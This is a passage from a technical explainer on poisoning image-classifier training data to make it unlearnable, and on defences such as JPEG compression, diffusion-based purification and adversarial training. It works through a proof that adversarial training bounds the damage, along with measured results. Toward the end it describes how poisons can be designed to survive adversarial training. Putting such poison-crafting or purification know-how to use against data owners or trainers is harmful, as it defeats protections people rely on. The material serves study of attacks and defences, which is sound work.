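| Error-minimizing noise, per image | 10.09 | 85.24 | 86.37 | 88.01 |
| Neural tangent attack | 11.23 | 85.64 | 82.15 | 89.00 |
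| Autoregressive noise | 17.18 | 85.11 | 87.21 | 80.20 |
| Adversarial poison | 7.19 | 84.36 | 47.46 | 61.19 |

A ResNet-18 trained on clean data usually scores about 94%. Compression is weakest on the coarse grid, as expected if it mainly removes fine detail.

The two defences that use strong augmentation are weakest on adversarial poisons. Augmentations are designed to preserve the features that identify natural images, so if adversarial perturbations consist of such features, they should survive too. This is a better explanation than the perturbations being too complex for a small network, since a small network can fit the poisoned dataset almost perfectly. Unlike these augmentations, JPEG compression removes faint texture whether or not it helps to classify natural images.

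### Purifying the images

Purification uses a generative model to reconstruct each image without the poison. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* trains an autoencoder, called D-VAE, to compress each image and then rebuild it. Limiting how much information the compressed form can carry helps separate the perturbation from the rest of the image. The method needs no clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on purified images reached an accuracy of 91.42% with error-minimizing noise, 90.48% with adversarial poisons and 86.38% with Fu and colleagues' robust version of error-minimizing noise. Training on clean images gave 94.57%, which fell to 93.29% when those images were purified first.

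Other methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. These methods add enough noise to a poisoned image to hide the perturbation, then remove the noise. One of them, AVATAR, restored accuracy to more than 80% on every poison in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. But *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used an AVATAR model in its comparison that was trained on all 50,000 unprotected CIFAR-10 images, and a trainer who had those images would have little need for the poisoned copies.

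*BridgePure*, revised in May 2025, reports the strongest recovery across a wide range of poisons. It assumes that the data owner uses a public protection tool and that the trainer has a few unprotected images of the same kind, such as photographs posted before the owner began using the tool. The trainer runs these images through the tool to get before-and-after pairs. A diffusion model trained on the pairs learns to turn a protected image back into the original, starting from the protected image instead of random noise.

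With 4,000 pairs, accuracy on nine CIFAR-10 poisons was between 92.91% and 93.93%, compared with 94.01% on clean data. With 500 pairs, it was still above 93% on seven of them, but only 86.81% on adversarial poisoning and 84.34% on robust error-minimizing noise. On a set of face photographs with error-minimizing noise, 500 pairs raised accuracy from 1.72% to 87.80%, compared with 87.84% on clean data. The CIFAR-10 figures are the best of four settings for each poison, so a trainer without clean test images to choose between them might do slightly worse.

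This result depends more on access to the protection tool than on a weakness in any particular pattern. *BridgePure* worked on the one-pixel change, synthetic noise and perturbations containing natural features because it learned what to remove from pairs of original and protected images. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services verify who owns the images they process, which would make such pairs harder to collect. Verification wouldn't help against a trainer who already has both versions of some images.

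## The proof that adversarial training limits the damage

Most of the defences described so far depend on some property of the poison or on access to the tool that made it. Adversarial training needs only a limit on how far the poisoner moved each image. Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if adversarial training allows changes at least that large, a network's average loss on clean data cannot exceed its average worst-case loss on the poisoned data. Adversarial training tries to minimise this worst-case loss, which the trainer can estimate from the poisoned images alone.

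### Natural risk and adversarial risk

The theorem compares two averages. Natural risk is the average loss of a classifier f on examples from a distribution D:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, natural risk is the error rate on unaltered inputs, so a natural risk of 0.08 means 92% natural accuracy.

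Adversarial risk is the quantity that adversarial training minimises, the average of the largest loss within a distance ε of each input:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\Delta(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here Δ is any measure of distance between inputs, such as the largest change to a pixel value. With the same 0-or-1 loss, an input counts as an error if the classifier misclassifies any point within ε of it. The input itself is one of those points, so adversarial risk is never lower than natural risk on the same data.

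### Describing the poisoner as a limit on movement

The poisoner turns the clean distribution D into a poisoned distribution D̂. Tao and colleagues measure how far apart they are with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distances treat each distribution as a pile of sand and measure how far the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. The ordinary version uses the average distance travelled, and the ∞ version uses the largest.

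Suppose a poisoner changes one image in a hundred by 50 steps on the pixel scale and leaves the rest alone. The average change is half a step, but the largest is 50. A limit on the average would let a poisoner alter a few images beyond recognition, whereas a limit on the largest change applies to every image.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give an equivalent definition: the ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most ε exactly when one can pair their points so that, with probability 1, the points in a pair are at most ε apart. Tao and colleagues also set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the examples in a pair always have the same label.

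The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around D is the set of all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of D. It contains every dataset, treated as a distribution, that a poisoner can make by moving inputs by at most ε and keeping their labels, however the poisoner chooses the changes. The poisoner's two-level problem becomes a search of this ball for the distribution on which training produces the classifier with the highest natural risk on D.

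This formulation treats the data as an unordered collection, which fits the usual practice of shuffling images during training. If the trainer processed the examples as a sequence, a poisoner might also exploit their order, but Tao and colleagues leave that case out.

### The bound and its proof

If D̂ lies within the ball of radius ε around D, then for every classifier f,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\ \le\ \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

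The proof takes four steps:

1. Pair each poisoned input x̂ with its clean original x. The two have the same label y and are at most ε apart.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies within ε of x̂. It is one of the points over which adversarial risk takes the maximum.
3. The largest loss in that region is therefore at least as large as the loss at the original:

$$\ell(f(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{\Delta(\hat{x},x')\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

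4. Average both sides over all pairs. The left side becomes the natural risk on clean data, and the right side becomes the adversarial risk on poisoned data.

The trainer does not need to find the originals. Suppose a network classifies 700 of 1,000 poisoned images correctly throughout the region within ε of each image. The originals of those 700 images lie in those regions, so the network must classify them correctly too. Its accuracy on all 1,000 originals is therefore at least 70%, even if it misclassifies the other 300.

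The inequality holds for any classifier, however it was trained. It holds even if the poisoner knows the victim's architecture and training routine, because the proof uses nothing about the poison except its size.

The proof does not involve features, so it applies equally to adversarial poisons, error-minimizing noise and random class patterns, provided they stay within the budget. Recovery under adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that a poison works through non-robust features, because the same bound would apply if it worked through an artificial shortcut.

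### Why the data alone cannot support a better guarantee

Tao and colleagues' full theorem also states that the adversarial risk of f on the poisoned data equals its highest natural risk on any distribution within ε of the poisoned one. Any of those distributions could have been the clean data, so someone who knows only the poisoned distribution and the poisoner's budget cannot guarantee a lower natural risk for f.

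The equality comes from distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions that must perform well under every distribution in some set. A survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), constructs the worst distribution by moving each input to the reachable point with the highest loss. Its proof assumes that the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, as pixel values do, and that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, so the result covers error rates.

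Pydi and Jog show that adversarial risk can be undefined for some very irregular classifiers under one common mathematical convention, and that a different convention removes the problem for ordinary numerical inputs. This matters for stating the theorem rigorously but has little bearing on image classifiers in practice.

### A worked example with Gaussian data

The bound limits the damage, but Tao and colleagues use their model of strong and weak coordinates to explain what adversarial training changes in the classifier. The strong coordinate, or robust feature, has mean y, where y is the label, and each of the d weak coordinates, or non-robust features, has mean ηy. Every coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

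The calculations below again use σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000 (so dη² = 1), with a poison budget of ε = 2η = 0.02.

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of the weighted sum of the coordinates. If the class means are m and −m, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The best weights are proportional to m, the mean of the data used for training. To find the accuracy on clean data after poisoning, one takes w from the poisoned means and m from the clean ones.

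With clean data, the weights are 1 for the strong coordinate and 0.01 for each weak one. Then w·m = 1 + dη² = 2 and the length of w is √2, so accuracy is Φ(√2), or 92.1%.

The poisoner moves the mean of each weak coordinate from 0.01 to −0.01, and the best classifier for the poisoned data gives each of these coordinates a weight of −0.01. On clean data, w·m = 1 − dη² = 0, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(0), or 50%.

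The poisoner strengthens the weak coordinates by moving each of their means from 0.01 to 0.03. With weights of 0.03 on these coordinates, w·m = 1 + 3dη² = 4 and the length of w is √10, so accuracy is Φ(4/√10) = Φ(1.265), or 89.7%.

Adversarial training changes the weights of a linear classifier by training it against the worst perturbation, which moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This has the same effect as shrinking each coordinate of the class means towards zero by ε, and setting it to zero if its size is less than ε. The best robust weights are proportional to these shrunken means.

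With the reversed poison, the weak means have size 0.01, less than the defence budget of 0.02. They shrink to zero, so the classifier uses only the strong coordinate. Its accuracy on clean data is Φ(1), or 84.1%.

With the strengthened poison, the weak means shrink from 0.03 to 0.01 and the strong mean from 1 to 0.98. On clean data, w·m = 0.98 + 1 = 1.98 and the length of w is about 1.400. Accuracy is Φ(1.414), or 92.1%, the same as the best possible classifier's after rounding.

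| Training data | Standard training: clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial training: clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy guaranteed by the bound after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Reversed weak coordinates | 50.0 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Strengthened weak coordinates | 89.7 | 92.1 | 91.9 |

The last column is 100% minus the classifier's adversarial error on its own training distribution. This guarantee is within about half a percentage point of the true accuracy in every row, partly because the worst perturbation nearly undoes the poison.

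### Why the two poisons recover differently

Strengthening shifts the mean of each weak coordinate further in the direction it already points, from η to η + ε for any poison budget ε. A classifier trained on the poisoned data gives these coordinates positive weights, so the worst-case perturbation subtracts ε and returns the mean to η. The classifier therefore trains on something very close to the clean data.

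Adversarial training cannot undo a reversal in this way. If the classifier gives a weak coordinate a negative weight, the worst perturbation moves its mean from −0.01 to +0.01, the clean value, where a negative weight does harm. If the weight is positive, the perturbation moves the mean further down, to −0.03, where a positive weight does harm. The classifier therefore does best by ignoring the coordinate, which loses whatever useful information it carried.

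This loss grows with the number of weak coordinates. With 40,000 of them, the best classifier for clean data would be 98.7% accurate. Standard training on the reversed data would give 9.0% accuracy, and adversarial training would give 84.1%. Adversarial training on clean data would also give 84.1%, because it discards the weak coordinates in both cases. The gap between 84.1% and 98.7% is therefore the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training, not an effect of the poison.

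The strengthened poison is mild to begin with. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, it lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, however many weak coordinates there are, although Tao and colleagues describe its effect as poor performance on clean data. The earlier example, with a signal planted in a million uninformative coordinates, did much more harm, lowering accuracy to about 58%.

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 shrinks those planted means to zero, so the classifier stops using the million extra coordinates and its accuracy returns to 92.1%. The same mechanism removes both artificial shortcuts and reversed natural features, as long as each coordinate's contribution is small enough for the defence budget to cancel.

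This analysis assumes linear classifiers, unlimited data and coordinates with independent noise. Tao and colleagues consider only linear classifiers because finding the best nonlinear one under attack is much harder. The model shows one way that adversarial training can work, but it may also work in other ways in image networks.

### Choosing the defence budget

The proof requires the defence budget to be at least as large as the poison budget, because otherwise the clean original may lie outside the region that adversarial training covers. The Gaussian model can be used to calculate how clean accuracy changes with the defence budget when the poison budget is fixed at 0.02.

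| Defence budget | Trained on clean data (%) | Trained on reversed data (%) | Trained on strengthened data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 89.7 |
| 0.005 | 91.0 | 67.2 | 90.3 |
| 0.01 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.02 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

With a defence budget of zero, which is standard training, the inequality fails on the reversed data because the classifier's error rate is 7.9% on poisoned examples but 50% on clean ones. It still fails with a budget of 0.005, where the adversarial error on poisoned data is 13.3% and the error on clean data is 32.8%.

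With a defence budget of 0.01, half the poison budget, the classifier trained on reversed data reaches its maximum accuracy. A defence budget at least as large as the poison budget is therefore sufficient for the guarantee but not always necessary for recovery. Half is enough here only because the poison budget is twice η. In general, the reversed means have size ε − η, so a poison much larger than the natural signal requires a defence budget almost as large as the poison budget.

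For image networks, the defence budget required depends on the poison. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that two poisons designed to withstand adversarial training fail once the defence budget exceeds half the poison budget. Zhu and colleagues prove that some poisons can remain effective when the defence budget is less than a quarter of the poison budget.

A budget that is too large can reduce accuracy and loosen the guarantee. At a budget of 0.03, the classifier trained on strengthened data discards the weak coordinates, and its accuracy drops from 92.1% to 84.1%. With a defence budget of 0.5, a classifier trained on the reversed data still uses the strong coordinate and is still 84.1% accurate, but the bound guarantees only 69.1%. At a budget of 1, the bound guarantees only 50%, which is no better than guessing.

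Adversarial training protects natural accuracy when the defence budget is at least as large as the poison budget. Robust accuracy is harder to protect, and Tao and colleagues (2022) guarantee robustness at ε by doubling the defence budget to 2ε.

### Measuring both budgets in the same way

The budgets of the poison and the defence can be compared only if both use the same distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A poison that changes each of them by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, a common choice, does not cover it. Conversely, a poison with a Euclidean length of 0.5 could put the whole change into one pixel value, so a defence would need a budget of 0.5 per pixel value, about 128/255, to guarantee protection.

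The one-pixel poison and the class-wise blurs from earlier sections both make changes far larger than 8/255, so the theorem gives no guarantee against them at the usual defence budget. Adversarial training may still work against them, but the theorem would not explain why.

The trainer can also choose a distance to suit a suspected shortcut. In the experiment with handwritten digits above photographs of cars and trucks, Shah and colleagues had tried adversarial training that let every pixel value change by up to 0.3, without success. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit pixels take any brightness and kept the photographs fixed. Under that distance, an image with a 0 lies within reach of the same photograph with a 1. A network with low adversarial risk has to classify both correctly, which it can do only by using the photograph. This change let the VGG-16 classify images with randomly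 chosen digits, on which the earlier method had left it at 51.6% accuracy. The new method requires knowing where the shortcut is, and a trainer facing an unfamiliar poison usually doesn't know that.

### When adversarial risk remains high

The bound is useful only if the trainer can make adversarial risk small. If a network has an adversarial error of 90% on ten-class data, the theorem guarantees only 10% accuracy on clean data.

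Even without a poison, low adversarial risk is hard to reach on photographs. Pydi and Jog point out that it can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart, since otherwise some point lies within ε of both. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares networks trained to resist perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy is 82% to 94% on clean images but 27% to 64% under a standard set of strong attacks. If a network matched the best of these results on poisoned data, its adversarial error of 36% would guarantee at least 64% clean accuracy. Actual accuracy can be much higher. In Tao and colleagues' tests on six CIFAR-10 poisons, it was 82.8% to 86.7%.

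One can also ask how far a poisoner could raise the lowest achievable adversarial risk. Any point within ε of a poisoned image is within 2ε of the clean original. A classifier's adversarial risk on poisoned data at budget ε is therefore no higher than its adversarial risk on clean data at budget 2ε. Combining this with the theorem gives, for the classifier f̂ that minimises adversarial risk on the poisoned data,

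$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(\hat f,\mathcal{D})\ \le\ \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\epsilon}(\hat f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})\ \le\ \min_f\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}^{2\epsilon}(f,\mathcal{D}),$$

where the superscripts show the budget. The right-hand side does not depend on the poison. In the Gaussian model it gives a strong guarantee. The classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has an adversarial accuracy of Φ(0.96), or 83.1%, at a budget of 0.04, so no poison with a budget of 0.02 can push adversarially trained linear classifiers below that figure.

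For CIFAR-10 and a poison budget of 8/255, the corresponding defence would have to resist changes of 16/255. The networks in *VanillaBench* reach at most 64% robust accuracy at 8/255, and their robust accuracy cannot be higher at 16/255. The theory therefore does not rule out considerable harm from poisoning, even when the trainer chooses the right defence budget.

Li and colleagues describe an older consensus that poisons can hardly harm an adversarially trained model if the defence budget is at least as large as the poison budget. The theorem does not support a claim that strong. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023) challenges the consensus with perturbations that make images of different classes share features. Such a poison is consistent with the theorem if it works by keeping adversarial risk high. Adversarial training can also recover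 only part of the lost accuracy. An adversarially trained network reached 74.5% test accuracy on the poison in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025).

### Finite data and imperfect training

The theorem concerns whole distributions, but the trainer has only a sample. The pairing argument also works on the sample, where it limits the loss on the clean originals of the training images. Accuracy on new images depends on how well the network generalises, which Tao and colleagues leave for future work to analyse.

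Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) provide part of that analysis in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*. They split a trained network's excess adversarial risk over the best possible network into two main sources of error. The optimisation gap arises because training may not find the weights with the lowest adversarial loss on the training set. The generalisation gap is the difference between adversarial risk on the whole distribution and on the training set. They focus on the generalisation gap because the optimisation gap was small in earlier experiments.

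Their method is based on how much the loss on an example changes, on average, when that example is swapped in or out of the training set. If the change is small, so is the generalisation gap. Under assumptions about how smoothly the loss varies, they derive an upper limit on the gap, and this limit grows with the defence budget. For convex losses, one part of the limit is proportional to the defence budget and does not shrink with more data if the number of training steps stays the same. An upper limit does not show that the gap itself grows, but it did grow in their experiments with ResNet-18s on four image datasets. The gap increased as the defence budget rose from 0 to 8/255, and was already large at 2/255.

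On CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs and then fell, while adversarial error on the training set approached zero. Low adversarial loss on the training set can therefore be falsely reassuring. A better check is to measure adversarial error on held-out poisoned images. Unlike ordinary validation accuracy, adversarial accuracy on these images should be a lower limit on clean accuracy, apart from sampling error, if the adversarial budget covers the poison.

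This check still depends on finding the worst perturbation for each image, but PGD finds only a local maximum, so it can underestimate adversarial risk. For each image, the pairing argument needs only a perturbation whose loss is at least as high as the loss at the clean original. PGD will often find one, but this isn't guaranteed. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training, which uses provable limits on the loss throughout the region instead of searching for a high-loss point.

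Trainers also usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, rather than the number of errors. If a network gets an image wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. Dividing the average adversarial cross-entropy by 0.69 therefore gives an upper limit on the error rate. For example, an average of 0.2 on the poisoned distribution would guarantee at most 29% errors on clean data. If the average is above 0.69, the limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

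## Measured results of adversarial training on poisoned data

In experiments, adversarial training usually recovers much more accuracy than the theorem guarantees. When the poison was not designed to resist adversarial training and both use the same perturbation budget, accuracy is usually within about three percentage points of what adversarial training reaches on clean data. Some experiments from 2026 are exceptions.

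### Six poisons at a matched budget

In their 2021 paper, Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10, with poison and defence budgets of 8/255. One was the auto-encoder noise of Feng and colleagues, and another was a random pattern for each class. They crafted the other four against a standard network trained on clean data. Two use adversarial perturbations, which move each class towards another class. The other two use hypocritical perturbations, which lower the loss on the correct label by strengthening features that the network already associates with that label. Each pair includes one poison with a separate perturbation for every image and one with a single perturbation per class.

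The victim was a ResNet-18. For comparison, they also trained it on images with fresh random noise of up to 8/255 added.

| Training data | Standard training (%) | Random-noise training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| Auto-encoder noise | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Adversarial, per image | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Adversarial, per class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
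| Hypocritical, per image | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| Hypocritical, per class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| Random class patterns | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

Adversarial training averaged 84.65% accuracy when trained on the six poisons, half a point below its accuracy when trained on clean data. Two of the poisons gave higher accuracy than clean data. The Gaussian model predicts this for poisons that strengthen natural features, but only one of the two does that, and the per-class hypocritical poison, which also strengthens them, gave lower accuracy than clean data. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points mean little.

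Tao and colleagues also tried two variants of adversarial training. Friendly adversarial training, which uses milder perturbations, averaged 86.2% accuracy on the poisons and 87.43% on clean data. A variant that gives some training images more weight than others averaged 81.6% on the poisons and 81.90% on clean data.

Fowl and colleagues found a similar recovery with their class-targeted poison. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 7.25% to 83.01%, averaged over five runs. The best of the six other defences they tried, training with clipped and noisy gradients, reached 24.61%. They conclude that no defence, including adversarial training, effectively recovers the accuracy of a model trained on clean data, but their comparison is with standard training, which reached 94.56% on clean data. Adversarial training lowers accuracy even without a poison, and this probably explains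 most of the remaining gap.

Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training also substantially improved accuracy on four other architectures and on a two-class ImageNet problem with a budget of 0.1. It helped against every poison they tried on a self-supervised task, in which a network learns features by predicting how far an image has been rotated.

### Why the noise has to be worst-case

Random-noise training uses perturbations of the same maximum size as adversarial training, but it improved accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points on five of the six poisons. Fowl and colleagues' network did no better with random noise, with an accuracy of 6.55%.

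PGD can cancel a planted pattern that random noise of the same size barely affects. Suppose a network recognises the pattern by adding up all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If the poisoner moves every value by 8 in the direction of its weight, the sum rises by 24,576. Random noise between −8 and 8 mostly cancels out. It typically changes the sum by about 256, or 1% of the pattern's contribution, so the network still recognises the pattern. PGD can move every value by 8 against its weight, which lowers the sum by 24,576 and cancels the pattern completely.

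In practice, adding random noise to poisoned images never gives the network anything close to the clean originals to train on. Each original lies within the region the noise can reach, but a random draw would have to reverse the perturbation at thousands of pixel values to recover it.

The exception in the table is the random class pattern, on which random-noise training raised accuracy from 10.12% to 27.56%. Tao and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible reason is that convolutional networks first process small patches, where random noise cancels less completely. By the same calculation, the noise over a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels is typically 11% of the pattern's contribution. A random pattern also has no larger structure that the network could recognise by combining many patches.

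### How large the defence budget has to be

Fu and colleagues tested defence budgets from 0 to 4/255 against CIFAR-10 poisons with a budget of 8/255. These defence budgets are all too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

| Defence budget | Clean data (%) | Error-minimizing noise (%) | Gap (points) | Class-targeted adversarial poison (%) | Neural tangent attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
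| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 81.46 | 22.51 | 16.27 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 71.66 | 92.16 | 41.53 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 20.94 | 90.53 | 85.13 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 3.19 | 89.55 | 89.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 0.89 | 88.02 | 88.96 |

The gap column compares error-minimizing noise with clean data at the same defence budget. A budget of 1/255 barely helps against this noise, and most of the recovery comes between 1/255 and 3/255. At 4/255, the noise lowers accuracy by less than one point. Fu and colleagues also tested four other architectures at 4/255, and none of the three poisons lowered accuracy by more than about two and a half points on any of them.

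One explanation for the recovery in accuracy is based on the training loss. Error-minimizing noise keeps the loss low in standard training, but PGD raises it again during adversarial training. As the defence budget grows, the loss curve on the poisoned data approaches the curve on clean data until the two coincide. The noise then no longer makes the training set easier to fit, so the network has to learn from the images themselves.

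This does not explain why half the poison budget is enough. One reason may be that the perturbations don't match the network's detector exactly. Suppose each pixel value moves by 8, but only three quarters of the values move in the direction of their weights. The other quarter partly cancel them, so the average contribution is 4 per value. PGD can move every value against its weight, so it needs a budget of only 4 to cancel the pattern. PGD also only has to make the pattern less useful for fitting the training data than the photographs' own features. The theorem cannot rely on either effect, because it has to cover a poison that matches the network perfectly.

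If this account is right, a pattern shared by a whole class should need a larger defence budget than perturbations that differ between images, since the network can match its weights more closely to a fixed pattern. Tao and colleagues' budget sweep partly supports this. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length and gave every poison a budget of 0.5. The defence budget that gave a ResNet-18 the highest accuracy on clean images was about 0.4 for the per-class adversarial and hypocritical poisons, but only about 0.25 for the per-image versions. Adversarial training itself reduces accuracy on clean images, so these budgets also reflect that loss.

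Random class patterns are an exception. Every image in a class shares the pattern, yet a defence budget of about 0.1 removed much of its effect. Networks may barely learn random patterns of this length, which had no effect in some of the earlier experiments. If so, weakening the pattern slightly would be enough to remove much of its effect.

The required budget also depends on the dataset. Fu and colleagues reached 71.47% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with error-minimizing noise and a defence budget of 1/255, compared with 71.90% on clean data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 22.08% with the same budget. They do not explain the difference.

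### Separating the poison's damage from the defence's cost

A network adversarially trained on poisoned data is less accurate than a standard network trained on clean data, because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data and the poison lowers it further. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 9.4 points, and the most harmful poison lowered it by another 2.3.

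Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on harder datasets. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with a defence budget of 4/255, it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 by 11.8 points, and the three poisons lowered it by another one to two. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 14.0 points, from 80.66% to 66.62%, and the poisons lowered it by another three to three and a half. For the full ImageNet dataset, Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training on clean data. They do not give the defence budget, which strongly affects the size of the drop.

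Some papers report the accuracy lost to the poison and the accuracy lost to adversarial training as a single figure. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that its poison left an adversarially trained network with 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original examples. That implies a baseline of 96%, which is typical of standard training on CIFAR-10 but far above what adversarial training usually reaches. If adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by nine or ten points, as it did for Tao and colleagues, the poison would account for about 12, which is still more than most poisons achieve against this defence.

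A trainer can lose less accuracy by choosing a smaller defence budget. On the ImageNet subset with error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 74.88% at 1/255 but 63.40% at 4/255. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 80.59% to 60.15%. At 16/255, accuracy was between 57.68% and 64.29% on the seven poisons they tested that were not built to resist adversarial training, so almost all of the loss came from the defence.

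However, a trainer who uses a defence budget smaller than the poison budget needs some clean labelled images to check that it works.

### Re-tests in 2026

Two papers from 2026 repeated these measurements with the same architecture and poison budget. Both confirm that a defence budget of 4/255 removes most of the damage from the older poisons. Their results at 2/255 differ from each other and from those of Fu and colleagues.

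| Training data | Defence budget | Fu and colleagues (%) | Liu and colleagues (%) | *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2/255 | 92.37 | 88.31 | 91.95 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 2/255 | 71.43 | 87.04 | 52.81 |
| Adversarial poison | 2/255 | 90.53 | 80.56 | 22.48 |
| Neural tangent attack | 2/255 | 85.13 | 79.46 | 87.87 |
| Clean | 4/255 | 89.51 | 86.41 | 89.77 |
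| Error-minimizing noise | 4/255 | 88.62 | 85.91 | 84.29 |
| Adversarial poison | 4/255 | 88.02 | 83.93 | 88.14 |
| Neural tangent attack | 4/255 | 88.96 | 82.52 | 88.36 |

With a defence budget of 4/255, the score for every poison in the table is within 5.5 points of the same paper's clean baseline. At 2/255, the score for adversarial poison ranges from 22.48% to 90.53%, so a small budget may work very well against one version of a poison and fail against another.

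A poison's strength under standard training does not predict the defence budget needed to remove its effect. Error-minimizing noise left almost the same accuracy under standard training in both 2026 papers, 24.82% for Liu and colleagues and 24.17% in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. After adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, the accuracies were 34 points apart. Differences in how the noise was crafted or in the adversarial training routine could explain the gap.

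Adversarial training with half the poison's budget does not always restore accuracy. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that, against a poison based on game theory, accuracy was 71.21% with a defence budget of 4/255 and 86.54% with 6/255. The second figure is within one percentage point of the clean baseline.

With a matched defence budget of 8/255, the same paper found accuracies between 82.70% and 84.57% for six older poisons, compared with 85.10% for clean data. Liu and colleagues found accuracies within about three points of their clean baseline of 80.59% for five poisons, but only 71.72% for autoregressive noise and 72.17% for a poison crafted from several saved copies of a network.

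The result for autoregressive noise conflicts with the 84.54% reported in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. Liu and colleagues limited the noise by its Euclidean length, so individual pixel values could change by more than 8/255 and the theorem might not apply. The other poison changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, so larger changes can't explain its effect.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* also introduces a poison that remains harmful at a matched budget. It alters the images so that a network's internal features become more alike within each class and less alike between classes. Although the poison is crafted without adversarial training, it reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 70.56% at a defence budget of 8/255, 14.5 points below the clean baseline, and to 45.55% at 6/255. The theorem allows such a loss, and the result shows that adversarial training at a matched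 budget does not always restore nearly all of the lost accuracy.

### Computing cost

Standard training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps makes seven more of each to find the perturbation, so it needs roughly eight times as much computation. Tao and colleagues took 25.9 minutes to train the standard CIFAR-10 classifier they used for crafting. At that ratio, adversarial training of the same network would take about three and a half hours.

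Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed, which would hardly deter someone training a small classifier but matters much more for a large model trained on millions of images. A trainer who tries several defence budgets must also repeat that computation for each one. Liu and colleagues argue that forcing this extra computation on the trainer is a practical victory for the data owner, even if the poison does little else. Adversarial training at 8/255 brought accuracy on their own poison to 79.25%, only 1.3 points below the clean baseline.

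The argument for adversarial training is weaker when a defence that needs less compute works. JPEG compression, for example, adds almost no compute to training and works against many of the same poisons. Adversarial training is most attractive to a trainer who doesn't know what kind of poison to expect, or who wants a robust model anyway.

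## Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

Adversarial training with half the poison's budget usually undoes the older poisons. A poisoner who expects this defence can plant a pattern strong enough that the network still relies on it after adversarial training, or can weaken the features that adversarially trained networks depend on, which leaves them less to learn. Most published designs plant a stronger pattern, and they work only when the poison budget is larger than the defence budget.

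### Robust error-minimizing noise

Error-minimizing noise makes the loss low at the perturbed image itself, but adversarial training uses the worst point nearby, where the loss is still high. Fu and colleagues therefore look for noise that lowers the worst-case loss:

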